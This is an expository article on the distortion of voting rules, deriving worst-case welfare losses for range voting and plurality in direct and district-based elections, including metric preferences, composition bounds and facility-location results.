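A direct range vote with honest values has a distortion of 1. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) shows that direct plurality with $m$ options has a distortion of at most $m^2$. At least $n/m$ of the $n$ voters rank the winner first, and each of them values it at $1/m$ or more, so the winner's welfare is at least $n/m^2$. No option's welfare can exceed $n$, so the ratio between the best option's welfare and the winner's is at most $m^2$.

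A closer count gives a ratio of exactly $1 + m^2/2$. Suppose ten voters each rank a different one of ten options first, and a wins the tie. The voter who ranks a first values every option at 0.1. The voter who ranks b first values it at 1, and the other eight each value b and their own first choice at 0.5. In total, a is worth 0.1 and b is worth 5.1, which is 51 times as much.

No deterministic rule that uses only rankings has a distortion that grows more slowly than $m^2$. Some respected rules do far worse, including the Borda count, which gives an option $m-1$ points for each first place, $m-2$ for each second place and so on. If three voters have different first choices among four options and all rank x second, x wins with 6 points, because no other option can get more than 5. But if each voter values only their first choice, x is worth nothing to anyone, so the distortion is infinite.

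### The bounds for districts

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues work out the distortion for $k$ districts of equal size and weight, where the option that wins the most districts wins the election.

| Rule | Direct vote | $k$ equal districts | Ten options, direct | Ten options, four districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | $1$ | $1 + mk/2$ | 1 | 21 |
| Plurality | $1 + m^2/2$ | $1 + 3m^2k/4$ | 51 | 301 |

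The district formulas are exact when there are more options than districts. Four districts can therefore elect an option with less than 5 percent of the best possible welfare, even with perfect information about their own voters' values.

The worst-case loss is larger when districts are unequal. If districts of different sizes have equal weight, the loss depends mainly on the ratio of the whole electorate to the smallest district, because that district's winner may win the election. If weights can also vary freely, the smallest district may have more than half the total weight and decide the election alone. For range voting, the loss is then 1 plus $m$ times the ratio of voters outside the smallest district to voters inside it.

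Suppose 400 voters choose among ten options, with 10 voters in one district and 130 in each of the other three. If the districts have equal weight, the worst-case loss is a factor of 261 under range voting and 3,301 under plurality. If the smallest district outweighs the other three combined, these factors rise to 391 and 3,951.

### Proof of the range-voting bound

Suppose there are $k$ districts with $\lambda$ voters each, option $a$ wins the election, and option $b$ is the best option. Let $A$ be the number of districts that $a$ wins and $B$ the number that $b$ wins. Since $a$ wins the election, $B \le A$.

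The proof starts with a lower limit on the winner's value. In a district that a won, no option has a higher total than a. The totals of all $m$ options add up to $\lambda$, since each voter's values sum to 1, so a's total is at least the average, $\lambda/m$. Let $S$ be a's total value in all the districts it won. Then

$$SW(a) \ge S \ge \frac{A\lambda}{m}.$$

Next comes an upper limit on the value of b, which depends on who won the district:

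- Where a won, b's total is no higher than a's. Across these districts b is worth at most $S$.
- Where b won, each voter values it at 1 or less. These districts contribute at most $B\lambda$.
- Where some other option c won, c's total is at least as high as b's, and the two together cannot exceed $\lambda$. So b is worth at most $\lambda/2$ in each of these $k - A - B$ districts.

The sum is

$$SW(b) \le S + B\lambda + (k-A-B)\frac{\lambda}{2} = S + (k+B-A)\frac{\lambda}{2} \le S + \frac{k\lambda}{2},$$

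where the last step uses $B \le A$. Dividing by $SW(a)$, which is at least $S$, gives

$$\frac{SW(b)}{SW(a)} \le 1 + \frac{k\lambda}{2S} \le 1 + \frac{mk}{2A} \le 1 + \frac{mk}{2}.$$

The factor $k$ appears because the winner may have support in only one of the $k$ districts, and the factor $m$ because even in that district an average voter may value the winner at only $1/m$.

### An election that reaches the bound

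The bound is exact if some election turns every inequality in the proof into an equality. The following election does this with ten options and four districts of 100 voters.

| District | Voters' values | Total for a | Total for b | District winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 for every option, a very slightly ahead | 10 | 10 | a |
| Second | 1 for b | 0 | 100 | b |
| Third | 0.5 each for c and b, c very slightly ahead | 0 | 50 | c |
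| Fourth | 0.5 each for d and b, d very slightly ahead | 0 | 50 | d |
| **All** | | **10** | **210** | |

Four options win one district each, so they tie. If a wins the tie, the welfare loss is a factor of 21. Voters in the first district hardly care which option wins, but their choice counts as much as the second district's unanimous choice. The third and fourth districts nearly chose b, but this does not affect the second stage.

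The same loss can occur under any tie-breaking rule, because some election gives the lukewarm district to the option that the rule favours. A second lukewarm district would avoid the tie. If a wins two such districts, b wins a unanimous one and c wins a nearly split one, then a is worth 20 and b is worth 170, which is 8.5 times as much. In general, the factor in this version is $1 + m(k-1)/4$, about half the maximum when there are many districts.

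### What plurality adds

The same method works for plurality, but each step allows a greater loss. A district's plurality winner may be the first choice of only $\lambda/m$ voters, and each of them may value it at only $1/m$. The winner's guaranteed value in the district therefore falls from $\lambda/m$ to $\lambda/m^2$.

The best option, b, can also be worth more in districts it loses. A voter who ranks b second or lower values it at 1/2 or less. If b loses a district, at most half the voters there rank it first, so it can be worth up to $\lambda/2 + \lambda/4 = 3\lambda/4$. In the districts that a wins, b can exceed a's total by up to $\lambda/2$. Adding these up as before gives $1 + 3m^2k/4$.

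In the worst case for ten options and four districts, ten copies of the ten-voter electorate described earlier replace the first district, so that a is worth 1 and b is worth 51 there. The second district stays unanimous for b. In each of the third and fourth, half the voters rank a local favourite first but divide their value equally between it and b, and the other half value b at 1. The local favourites win on a tie-break, although b is worth 75 in each of these districts. Across all four districts, b is worth 301.

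Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also prove a general bound for any in-district rule, based on the rule's own distortion $\gamma$ in a direct vote. For equal districts it is

$$\gamma + \frac{\gamma^2 mk}{\gamma+1}.$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the range-voting result. For plurality, where $\gamma$ grows as $m^2$, the bound is of order $m^3k$, which is too large by a factor of $m$. The general proof allows for a district in which the best option is worth only $\lambda/m$ and the winner is worth $1/\gamma$ as much. A plurality winner can't be worth that little, because at least $\lambda/m$ voters rank it first.

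### With two options, the loss has a ceiling

With two options, a short argument shows that a country with hundreds of constituencies does not risk an enormous loss, even though the formulas grow with the number of districts.

Since every voter's two values sum to 1, the two options together are worth $n$. The winning option a won at least half the districts, which contain at least half the voters. With range voting, it has at least half the value in each of those districts. Its welfare is therefore at least $n/4$, which leaves at most $3n/4$ for b:

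$$\frac{SW(b)}{SW(a)} \le \frac{3n/4}{n/4} = 3.$$

With plurality, at least half the voters in a's districts prefer a, and each of them values it at 1/2 or more. Option a is then worth at least $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12\, n = n/8$, so the ratio is at most 7. Neither argument depends on the number of districts, and both also work for districts of unequal size if their weights match their populations.

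| Two options | Winner's guaranteed share of total value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct vote, range | 1/2 | 1 |
| Direct vote, plurality | 1/4 | 3 |
| Districts, range inside each | 1/4 | 3 |
| Districts, plurality inside each | 1/8 | 7 |

Leaving out intensity and leaving out district margins each halve the guaranteed share, so they do equal harm by this measure. Real elections could come close to these limits only in strange circumstances. In the earlier example of 101 districts of 101 voters, where A wins with 2,601 votes, the loss is a factor of 6.8 if all of A's supporters are indifferent and everyone else values B at 1.

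A similar ceiling exists for any number of options. The range-voting proof contains the term $mk/2A$, and the final bound replaces $A$ with 1, as if the winner had carried a single district. But $k$ districts can't have more than $m$ different winners, so the option with the most districts has at least $k/m$ of them. Putting $A \ge k/m$ into the proof gives

$$1 + \frac{m^2}{2} \quad \text{for range voting and} \quad 1 + \frac{3m^3}{4} \quad \text{for plurality,}$$

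for any number of equal districts. With $m = 2$ these are 3 and 7 again.

When there are more districts than options, the ceilings are lower than the original bounds, often by a large factor. For 650 equal constituencies and three parties, the original bounds, which depend on $k$, allow a loss by a factor of 976 under range voting and about 4,400 under plurality, while the ceilings are 5.5 and 21.25. With equal districts, a loss by a factor of 100 requires at least 15 options under range voting or 6 under plurality. The very large numbers therefore describe decisions with many serious options, such as choosing a site or a standard, better than they describe national elections.

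### Why a cleverer second stage doesn't help

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues considered only second stages that elect the option with the most districts or the most weight. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris proved in 2024 that no over-districts rule without a random element can slow the growth of the loss. For equal districts, the loss remains of order $km$ when districts use values and $km^2$ when they use rankings.

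The argument for values relies on locality, the property that the same list of names always produces the same winner. Suppose the $k$ districts report $k$ different names, and the rule elects one of them, say $a_1$. The same list could arise if the district that reported $a_1$ was lukewarm, so that $a_1$ was worth only $\lambda/m$ there. In every other district, the voters may value the local favourite at just over 1/2 and a common second choice $x$ at just under 1/2. Option $x$ is then worth about $1 + m(k-1)/2$ times as much as $a_1$, although no district reported it. With ten options and four districts, the factor is 16. The same argument applies whichever name the rule elects, with the district that reported that name as the lukewarm one.

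The argument for rankings is longer because the in-district rule could be any ordinal rule. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris first show that a district must pick some voter's first choice, since any other option might be worth nothing, as in the Borda example. They then consider a district whose voters form $m/2$ equal groups with different first choices. The option that wins this district may have only $2\lambda/m$ supporters, each of whom values it at $1/m$. If it also wins the election, and the voters in each other district all rank that district's favourite first and x second, x can be worth about $m^2(k-1)/4$ times as much as the winner.

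It remains to show that no rule can always avoid electing an option from a divided district. Suppose the rule elects $a_1$ from the list $a_1, \dots, a_k$. Take a divided district in which some voters rank $a_1$ first and the others rank options from outside the list first. If the district picks $a_1$, the rule elects an option from a divided district, which is the bad case. If the district picks another option $b_1$, replace $a_1$ with $b_1$ on the list. If the rule now elects $b_1$, the bad case occurs again. Otherwise the rule elects one of the remaining original options, and we replace that option in the same way. After at most $k$ replacements, every option on the list comes from a divided district, and the rule has to elect one of them.

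This result also depends on having many options. The construction uses $m/2 + 2k$ of the $m$ options, so it needs at least four times as many options as districts.

The result for values has a different gap. It assumes that a district picks an option that all its voters rank first, if there is one, but the district might do better for the whole population by submitting a compromise instead. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris show that even without this assumption the loss can reach $\sqrt{k}$. In their example, every voter in a district values a local favourite at 1/2 and divides the other half equally among $\sqrt{k}$ options that are also popular elsewhere. The district can't know whether other districts have the same favourite. If they all do, picking one of the shared options loses a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, and if every district has a different favourite, picking the favourite loses the same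 factor. It is an open question whether a rule that sometimes passes over a unanimous favourite can do better than $km$.

Drawing lots among the district winners in the second stage can partly avoid these limits. The range-voting results also assume that voters report their true values. Any deterministic rule that never rewards a false report has a distortion at least of order $nm$, even in a direct vote. Always electing one fixed voter's favourite option achieves this order, because that option has a total value of at least $1/m$ and no option has a total value above $n$. Districts can use the same rule, so among such rules, voting by districts doesn't increase the order of the loss.

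### Premises a critic can reject

All these bounds assume that each voter's values sum to 1. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the reasons for this assumption. It gives each voter an equal say and prevents voters from gaining influence by inflating their numbers. Researchers could also hardly prove useful bounds without it, a reason Aziz calls somewhat self-serving.

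"Equal say" is debatable, however, because with two options a keen voter adds a full point to the difference between the options' totals, while an indifferent voter adds nothing. One alternative is to set each voter's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes Amartya Sen's 1970 remark that several such scales have comparable symmetry, so none is obviously the fair one. That paper tentatively favours giving everyone's values the same variance. It also shows that recalculating any scale of this kind for each set of options can produce cycles, in which society chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

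Some of the results depend on the scale. On the scale from 0 to 1, every voter's first choice is worth 1. With two options, range voting and plurality are then the same rule, and the largest loss with districts is 3. With many options, a plurality winner is worth at least $\lambda/m$ in a district it wins, so the loss is at most $mk$. For ten options and four districts, this bound is 40, compared with 301 on the sum-to-one scale. The extra factor of $m$ for plurality therefore comes from voters whose first choice is worth almost nothing to them, and only the sum-to-one scale allows such voters.

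The change does not reduce range voting's worst-case loss. If the first district divides equally among ten favourites, and all voters in the other three districts value a local favourite at 1 and b at just under 1, the winner is worth 10 and b is worth 310. The loss therefore rises from 21 to 31. It grows in proportion to $km$ even without the sum-to-one assumption.

Some critics object to adding up values at all. In *Optimal social choice functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) say the approach requires that people have measurable values, that these values can be meaningfully compared between people, and that the goal is to maximize their sum. They acknowledge that none of these requirements holds in every setting, but think all three hold at least approximately in many economic applications.

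Aziz offers a defence that doesn't require comparisons between people. If an outcome achieves a fraction $\alpha$ of the maximum welfare on the sum-to-one scale, then no other option can be at least $1/\alpha$ times as good for every voter, on any scale. This is true but adds nothing for the district procedures discussed here. A plurality winner is some voter's first choice, and a range-voting winner has the highest total in some district, so no other option could be better for everyone, even by a small factor. Anyone who rejects comparisons between people therefore has little reason to care whether the loss is 21 or 301.

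A second premise is that the worst case matters. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) point out in *Beyond the worst case* that distortion measures a rule by its most damaging electorate, however rare. The elections that reach the bounds are very contrived, and simulations with real ratings produce much smaller losses when the districts are random.

Average welfare losses depend on what one assumes about voters. Caragiannis and Fehrs draw each voter's value for each option at random and divide the expected welfare of the best option by that of the winner. If values are spread evenly over an interval of non-negative numbers, this ratio is at most 2 even for a rule that ignores the votes. But if each voter values an option at 1 with probability $1/nm$ and at 0 otherwise, every rule based on rankings loses a factor of order $m$ in a direct vote, about as much as choosing an option at random. On average,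 only one voter then values any option above 0, and the rankings don't identify that voter.

The worst-case measure also gives odd advice about voting rules. It ranks plurality above the Borda count and above Copeland's rule, which elects the option that wins the most pairwise contests. Most theorists would put them in the opposite order. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, trace this to the assumption that voters rank options without error. In their model, values lie between 0 and 1, and a voter ranks option x above option y with probability

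$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u_x-u_y)}},$$

where $u_x$ and $u_y$ are the voter's values and a higher $\beta$ means fewer errors. With $\beta = 5$, a voter with values of 0.6 and 0.5 ranks the two correctly 62 percent of the time, and a voter with values of 1 and 0 does so 99 percent of the time. Lukewarm voters then largely cancel one another out. In a large direct vote, Borda and Copeland lose at most a factor of about 5.1 at this level of error, however many options there are. Plurality with 100 options can lose a factor of nearly 49.

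Errors do not improve district voting in the same way. Suppose slightly more than half of a large number of equal districts contain only voters who lean very slightly towards a, and the voters in the rest value b at 1 and a at 0. With errors, the votes in the districts that lean towards a split almost evenly, so b easily wins a direct vote. But if the districts are large enough, a still wins each of those districts by a narrow margin. The second stage ignores the size of the margins, so a wins the election even though b would give nearly three times as much welfare.

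One can also reject these results' assumption that preferences are unstructured. The bad cases require voters in different places to value the options in almost unrelated ways. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) represents each voter and each option by a list of $d$ numbers, and the two lists determine how much the voter values the option. A variant of plurality then has a distortion of order $d^2$ in a direct vote, however many options there are. Anshelevich and colleagues report that if voters and options are points in a space and voters prefer closer options, the best deterministic rule based on rankings has a distortion of 3 in a direct vote.

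Finally, districts could send the second stage more than the name of their winner. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues mention the Eurovision Song Contest, in which each country gives points to its ten favourite songs. In the four-district election with a loss of 21, b won or came a very close second in three districts. If each district had reported its top two options, b would have been on at least three of the four lists.

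## The worst-case loss when voters and options have positions

Very large losses are possible under the sum-to-one assumption only when voters' values for different options are almost unrelated. In many decisions, those values are more constrained. If several towns choose a site for a hospital and everyone wants it nearby, two neighbours can't disagree much about any site, and someone who lives next to one site is about as far from the others as that site is.

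Under metric preferences, every voter and every option is a point in a space, and a voter's cost for an option is the distance between the two points. The space can be a map or a political space in which the axes are issues and distance measures disagreement. The aim is now to minimise the total distance, called the social cost, so distortion becomes the social cost of the elected option divided by the lowest possible social cost. *Approximate mechanism design for distributed facility location* (Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2020) studied districts whose voters and options lie on a line. *The Distortion of Distributed Metric Social Choice* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris, 2021) extended the analysis to any space.

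### What the triangle inequality adds

Distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point $x$ is never shorter than the direct route:

$$d(i,j) \le d(i,x) + d(x,j).$$

Suppose option $a$ wins although $b$ has the lower total cost, and let $D$ be the distance between them. The inequality limits the damage in two ways:

- No voter is more than $D$ worse off with $a$ than with $b$, because a voter can always reach $a$ by way of $b$.
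- A voter who prefers $a$ lives at least $D/2$ from $b$. Otherwise the route from $a$ to $b$ through that voter would be shorter than $D$.

If a share $s$ of the $n$ voters prefers $a$, only the other voters lose from its victory, so $a$ costs at most $(1-s)nD$ more than $b$. Since $b$ itself costs at least $snD/2$, the ratio of the two costs is at most

$$1 + \frac{(1-s)nD}{snD/2} = \frac{2}{s} - 1.$$

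With two options, a majority winner in a direct vote has $s \ge 1/2$, which gives a factor of 3. With equal districts that each follow their own majority, the winner may have the support of only a quarter of the voters, which gives a factor of 7. If the districts use exact distances instead of counting votes, the factor is 3 again. The same reasoning then applies with districts in place of voters, because at least half of the districts report $a$, and in each of those the average distance to $a$ is no greater than the average distance to $b$. None of these limits depends on the number of districts.

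### Eight voters and two sites

Each factor is attainable. Suppose a road has two possible sites, at 0 and 1, and eight voters, each living at 0.5 or 1. Those at 0.5 are slightly closer to site 0, so they prefer it, but the difference is too small to show in the table's rounded figures. Site 0 wins all ties. When there are districts, there are two, with four voters each.

| Procedure | Voters at 0.5 | Voters at 1 | Cost of site 0 | Cost of site 1 | Ratio |
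|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct vote on rankings | 4 | 4 | 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 6 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 3 |
| Districts, distances known | 4, all of the first district | 4, all of the second | 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 6 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 3 |
| Districts, rankings only | 2, half of the first district | 6, everyone else | 2 × 0.5 + 6 × 1 = 7 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 7 |

In the direct vote, the rankings split four to four, and the ballots don't show that site 0's supporters only slightly prefer it. The second row has the same eight people in the same homes. The first district measures the distances correctly and reports site 0 by a tiny margin, the second reports site 1 unanimously, and the second stage is tied. With only rankings, the first district is also tied, so two nearly indifferent voters out of eight decide the outcome. A direct vote that used distances would always choose site 1.

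These are the same factors, 3, 3 and 7, that two options gave under the sum-to-one assumption. The distances from a voter between 0 and 1 to the two sites add up to 1, so the arithmetic is identical. The earlier election with 101 districts, where no tie occurs, therefore loses a factor of 6.8 here too. As the number of options increases, the sum-to-one losses keep growing, but on a line suitable rules keep the factors at 3 and 7.

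Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris prove that no procedure can guarantee a loss below 3, even when the distances are known. Suppose a procedure always stays below 3, and that site 0 wins when two equal districts disagree (if site 1 wins instead, reverse the road).

1. A district whose voters all live at exactly 0.5 must report site 1. If it reported site 0, the second row of the table would occur.
2. Now take 50 districts at 0 and 51 at 0.5. The reports are 50 for site 0 and 51 for site 1. If site 1 wins, it costs 2.96 times as much as site 0, and the ratio approaches 3 as the number of districts grows. To stay below any fixed number under 3, the procedure must at some point let the minority of reports win.
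3. But the majority of reports has to win. A district at 0.25 must report site 0, since a country made up only of such districts would otherwise lose a factor of 3. Combine one such district with two at 1. Site 0 then costs 2.25 per three voters and site 1 costs 0.75, so site 1 must win with two reports against one. An induction extends this to every odd number of districts.

The second and third steps contradict each other. The proof for rankings has the same form and gives 7.

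The ratio between two costs depends on what counts as zero, which here means that the site is at the voter's door. If each of the eight voters also paid a fee equivalent to one unit of distance whichever site won, the costs in the last row would be 15 and 9 instead of 7 and 1. The ratio would fall from 7 to 1.7, although the difference would still be 6. The model also assumes that an extra kilometre is equally bad for everyone. That is reasonable for a walk to a clinic, but less so for a political programme, which one voter may care about far more than another at the same distance.

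### How the losses in the two stages combine

For more than two options, Anshelevich and colleagues prove a composition theorem, which turns known results about direct votes into results about districts. Take an in-district rule with distortion at most $\alpha$ and an over-districts rule with distortion at most $\beta$. The second stage treats each district winner as a voter who lives at that option's position. The distortion of the whole procedure is then at most

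$$\alpha + \beta + \alpha\beta.$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. Let $y_d$ be the winner of district $d$, $w$ the final winner and $o$ the best option. Let $C(x)$ be the average distance from voters to option $x$, $L$ the average distance from voters to their district's winner, and $R(x)$ the average distance from the district winners to $x$. Averages are taken within each district and then across districts.

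A voter can reach $w$ by way of the district winner, so $d(i,w) \le d(i,y_d) + d(y_d,w)$. Averaging over all voters gives

$$C(w) \le L + R(w).$$

Each district's winner costs its own voters at most $\alpha$ times as much as $o$ does, so $L \le \alpha\, C(o)$. The over-districts rule guarantees that $R(w) \le \beta R(o)$. It remains to limit $R(o)$, and here the detour goes through a voter: $d(y_d,o) \le d(i,y_d) + d(i,o)$, which averages to

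$$R(o) \le L + C(o) \le (1+\alpha)\,C(o).$$

Putting the pieces together,

$$C(w) \le \alpha\, C(o) + \beta(1+\alpha)\,C(o) = (\alpha+\beta+\alpha\beta)\,C(o).$$

If both stages use exact distances, $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and the bound is 3 in any space. $C$ counts every district equally, even when districts differ in size. Weighting each district winner by its district's population in the second stage bounds the average over all voters instead.

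With rankings only, the best in-district rule has $\alpha = 3$. One rule that achieves this is Plurality Matching, which Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah introduced in 2020. It elects an option $w$ for which the voters can be paired off in a particular way. Each voter $i$ gets a partner $p$, every voter serves as a partner exactly once, and $i$ likes $w$ at least as much as $p$'s favourite option $t$. Proving that such an option always exists is hard, but the factor of 3 then follows in one line:

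$$d(i,w) \le d(i,t) \le d(i,o) + d(o,p) + d(p,t) \le d(i,o) + 2\,d(p,o).$$

The last step holds because $p$ is at least as close to $t$ as to $o$. Summing over all voters gives three times the cost of $o$. If every voter is located at a favourite option, $d(p,t)$ is zero and the factor falls to 2. In the second stage, the "voters" are themselves options, so $\beta = 2$ and the theorem gives $3 + 2 + 6 = 11$.

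On a line, the second stage can do better without knowing any distances, because the median district winner minimises the total distance to the district winners and can be found from the order of the options alone. So $\beta = 1$, and the bound is $3 + 1 + 3 = 7$, which matches the example.

In the theorem, the second stage can elect an option that no district picked. If it must elect a district winner, the guarantees in general spaces weaken from 3 to 5 when the rule uses distances and from 11 to 19 when it uses rankings. On a line the guarantees stay the same, because the median of the district winners is itself a district winner.

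These results also require a second stage that uses the options' positions. In practice, second stages mostly count districts, and losses can then grow with the number of districts again. Suppose four equal districts choose among a site at 0 and three sites close to 1. The voters of one district live just left of 0.5 and pick site 0. Everyone else lives at 1, but each of the other districts picks a different one of the three nearby sites. The four sites tie, and if site 0 wins the tie-break, the cost is 7 times the minimum. With $k$ districts the factor is $2k-1$. The median rule would avoid this by electing one of the sites near 1. Plurality in the second stage prevents this growth only when there are two options, because it then agrees with the median.

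### Four ways to measure the cost

Anshelevich and colleagues consider four objectives to account for how the cost is spread. Each takes either the average or the maximum cost within each district, and then either the average or the maximum of those values across districts.

To see how they differ, suppose nine voters form three districts of three. Six voters live at 0 and three live at 10, and a library can go at 0 or at 5. Either the three voters at 10 share a district, or each district has one of them.

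| Objective | Cost of an option | Distant voters in one district: site 0, site 5 | One distant voter per district: site 0, site 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of averages | Mean of the district averages | 3.3, 5 | 3.3, 5 |
| Maximum of averages | Average distance in the worst-off district | 10, 5 | 3.3, 5 |
| Average of maxima | Mean, over districts, of the farthest voter's distance | 3.3, 5 | 10, 5 |
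| Maximum of maxima | Distance of the farthest voter anywhere | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |

The average of averages is the utilitarian standard with every district weighted equally, whatever its size. Site 0 is better by this standard in both cases, because six people gain 5 each and only three lose 5 each.

The maximum of averages expresses fairness between regions, the idea that no district should be badly off so that the others can be comfortable. Minimizing it moves the library to 5 if the distant voters make up a whole district, but not if they are scattered. The average of maxima measures each district by its worst-placed member, so minimizing it protects isolated people wherever they live but lets one remote district lose out to two others. The maximum of maxima depends only on the worst-off person, regardless of district boundaries.

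Under the two mixed objectives, the best site depends on how the boundaries group the nine people, even though they live in the same homes in both cases. Someone who thinks districts are just an administrative convenience has little reason to accept these objectives. They make more sense where the districts are communities with claims of their own, such as member countries.

### The current bounds

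The table gives the best known worst-case factors for procedures that don't use randomness. A range means that no such procedure can do better than the lower number and some procedure achieves the upper one. Here $1+\sqrt2 \approx 2.41$ and $2+\sqrt5 \approx 4.24$.

| Objective | Any space, distances known | Any space, rankings only | Line, distances known | Line, rankings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
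| Average of averages | 3 | 7 to 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Average of maxima | 3 | $2+\sqrt5$ to 7 | 3 | $2+\sqrt5$ |
| Maximum of averages | $1+\sqrt2$ to 3 | 5 | $1+\sqrt2$ | $2+\sqrt5$ |
| Maximum of maxima | $1+\sqrt2$ to 3 | 3 | $1+\sqrt2$ | 3 |

Most of these figures come from Anshelevich and colleagues. Voudouris (2023), in *Tight Distortion Bounds for Distributed Single-Winner Metric Voting on a Line*, completed the last column. In 2025 Abam and colleagues improved three of the four entries for rankings in general spaces. The entry they left open is the one that matters most for ordinary welfare comparisons, the range from 7 to 11 for average cost. The lower number comes from the two-site example, and the upper one from the composition theorem. (Lotteries bring several of the ranking-based factors down.)

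Abam and colleagues lowered the bound for the maximum of maxima from 5 to 3 with a rule that ignores almost everyone. Each district reports the favourite of an arbitrary voter, and the second stage elects an arbitrary district winner. The final winner $w$ is then the favourite of some voter $v$. For any other voter $u$,

$$d(u,w) \le d(u,o) + d(o,v) + d(v,w) \le d(u,o) + 2\,d(v,o),$$

and no distance on the right exceeds the maximum cost of $o$. No rule based on rankings can guarantee a better factor, so by this measure counting votes is no improvement on asking one person. This says more about the measure than about voting, since a single remote voter determines the cost of every option and rankings don't reveal how remote anyone is.

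For the average of maxima, the bound can be cut from 11 to 7 because the quality of the in-district rule hardly matters. The rule only has to avoid options that everyone in the district likes less than some other option. At least one voter in each district then weakly prefers the district winner to $o$, so the distance between the two options is at most twice that voter's distance from $o$. The resulting bound is $2\beta + 3$, which doesn't depend on $\alpha$ and equals 7 when $\beta = 2$.

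The third improvement was a proof that 5 is unavoidable for the maximum of averages. If a district's two voters disagree about which of two options is best, the in-district rule must pick one. Four options form six pairs, each with a loser, so some option $c$ must lose to at least two others, $a$ and $b$. Suppose the first district has one voter at $c$ and the other halfway between $c$ and $a$, at distance 1 from each. The second district has the same arrangement with $b$ in place of $a$. The districts choose $a$ and $b$, although $c$ has an average cost of only 0.5 in both. Option $a$ has an average cost of 2.5 in the second district, because the voters there are 2 and 3 away, and $b$ has the same average cost in the first. The second stage can't reliably elect $c$ as a compromise, because the fourth option is just as close to $a$ and $b$, so their rankings can't reliably distinguish it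 from $c$. The fourth option also has a cost of 2.5.

A simple procedure reaches 5. Each district uses a rule with $\alpha = 3$, and any district winner can then be the overall winner. A winner that is acceptable to its own district can't be very far from $o$, so it can't be very far from anyone close to $o$.

On a line, Voudouris reduced the worst-case factor for both mixed objectives from 5 to about 4.24 by moving away from the median. For the average of maxima, each district reports the favourite of its rightmost voter, and the second stage elects the report that lies a fraction $q$ of the way along from the left. The loss is at most the larger of

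$$\frac{3-q}{1-q} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2}{q} - 1.$$

The first expression applies when the winner is too far right and the second when it is too far left. At the median, $q = 1/2$, they equal 5 and 3. Both equal $2+\sqrt5$ at $q \approx 0.38$. Reporting the rightmost voter's favourite pushes the outcome to the right, and choosing a report left of the median in the second stage compensates for this. For the maximum of averages, the stages swap roles, so each district reports the favourite of the voter 38 percent of the way from left to right, and the rightmost report wins.

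### Overruling a unanimous district

On a line with known distances, requiring each district to report an option that all its voters prefer raises the worst-case loss for the two objectives based on a maximum across districts.

Suppose the options are at 1 and 3, and each of two districts reports its voters' unanimous favourite. If the first district's voters all live at 0 and the second's all live at 2, slightly closer to option 3, the reports are 1 and 3. Electing option 3 leaves the first district 3 away, while option 1 would have left everyone about 1 away. The reports are also 1 and 3 if the first district's voters all live at 2, slightly closer to option 1, and the second's all live at 4. Electing option 1 then leaves the second district 3 away, while option 3 would have left everyone about 1 away. Because the second stage receives the same reports in both cases, whichever option it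 elects will, in one of them, make the greatest distance between a voter and the winner about three times what it could have been.

Anshelevich and colleagues avoid this by letting a nearly indifferent district report something other than its best option. An option is acceptable to a district if its cost to the district is at most $\lambda$ times that of the district's best option. Each district reports its rightmost acceptable option, and the leftmost of the reported options wins.

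With $\lambda = 1+\sqrt2$, the rule chooses the right option in both cases. In the first, the district at 0 accepts only option 1, because option 3 is three times as far away. The district at 2 accepts both options and reports 3. Option 1 wins because it is the leftmost report. In the second case, the district at 2 again accepts both options and reports 3, although all its voters slightly prefer 1. The district at 4 accepts only option 3, so option 3 wins. This overrules the unanimous preference of the voters at 2, but they are almost as close to option 3 as to option 1, and the voters at 4 are much closer to option 3.

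The choice of $\lambda$ balances two risks:

- **The winner is too far left.** The district that reported it must have rejected the best option $o$, which therefore costs that district more than $\lambda$ times as much as its own favourite. The favourite is then close to the district's voters compared with $o$, and this limits the distance from the winner to $o$. The loss is at most $2 + 1/\lambda$.
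- **The winner is too far right.** The worst-hit district either finds the winner acceptable, and then loses at most a factor of $\lambda$, or has its own favourite even further right, and then does no worse with the winner than with $o$.

Setting $2 + 1/\lambda = \lambda$ gives $\lambda = 1+\sqrt2$, and no procedure can do better. For options at 0 and 2, a district at $2-\sqrt2$ must report 0 and a district at $2+\sqrt2$ must report 2, since otherwise a country with only one of these kinds of district would lose a factor of $1+\sqrt2$. If a country has one district of each kind, electing option 0 leaves the second district $2+\sqrt2$ away instead of $\sqrt2$, which is again a factor of $1+\sqrt2$. If the second stage elects option 2 instead, the mirror image of this example gives the same loss.

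In the sum-to-one model, it was unclear whether passing over a unanimous favourite could help much. Here it helps somewhat, improving the worst case from 3 to 2.41. But delegates would have to explain to their voters why they reported an option that every one of those voters liked less than their shared favourite. The rule also needs voters to report distances honestly, because they can make an option unacceptable by exaggerating their dislike of it. It can't be used with rankings alone, because the voters of a unanimous district might all be located exactly at their favourite, and reporting any other option could then be infinitely worse.

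### Sites anywhere on a line

In many location problems the facility can go anywhere along a road, not just at listed sites. Districts can then propose compromise locations. Filos-Ratsikas, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Distortion of Distributed Facility Location*, show that with districts of equal size, this lowers the best possible factor for total distance from 3 to 2.

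Their rule has each district ignore the quarter of its voters furthest to the left and the quarter furthest to the right, and report the average position of the rest. The median report wins. For example, suppose slightly more than half the districts have slightly more than half their voters at 0, and everyone else is at 1. If each district reports its median voter's position, 0 wins with the support of about a quarter of the population, and the voters' total distance from the winner is about 3 times the minimum. Under the new rule, the divided districts report about 0.5, which wins and reduces the total distance to about twice the minimum.

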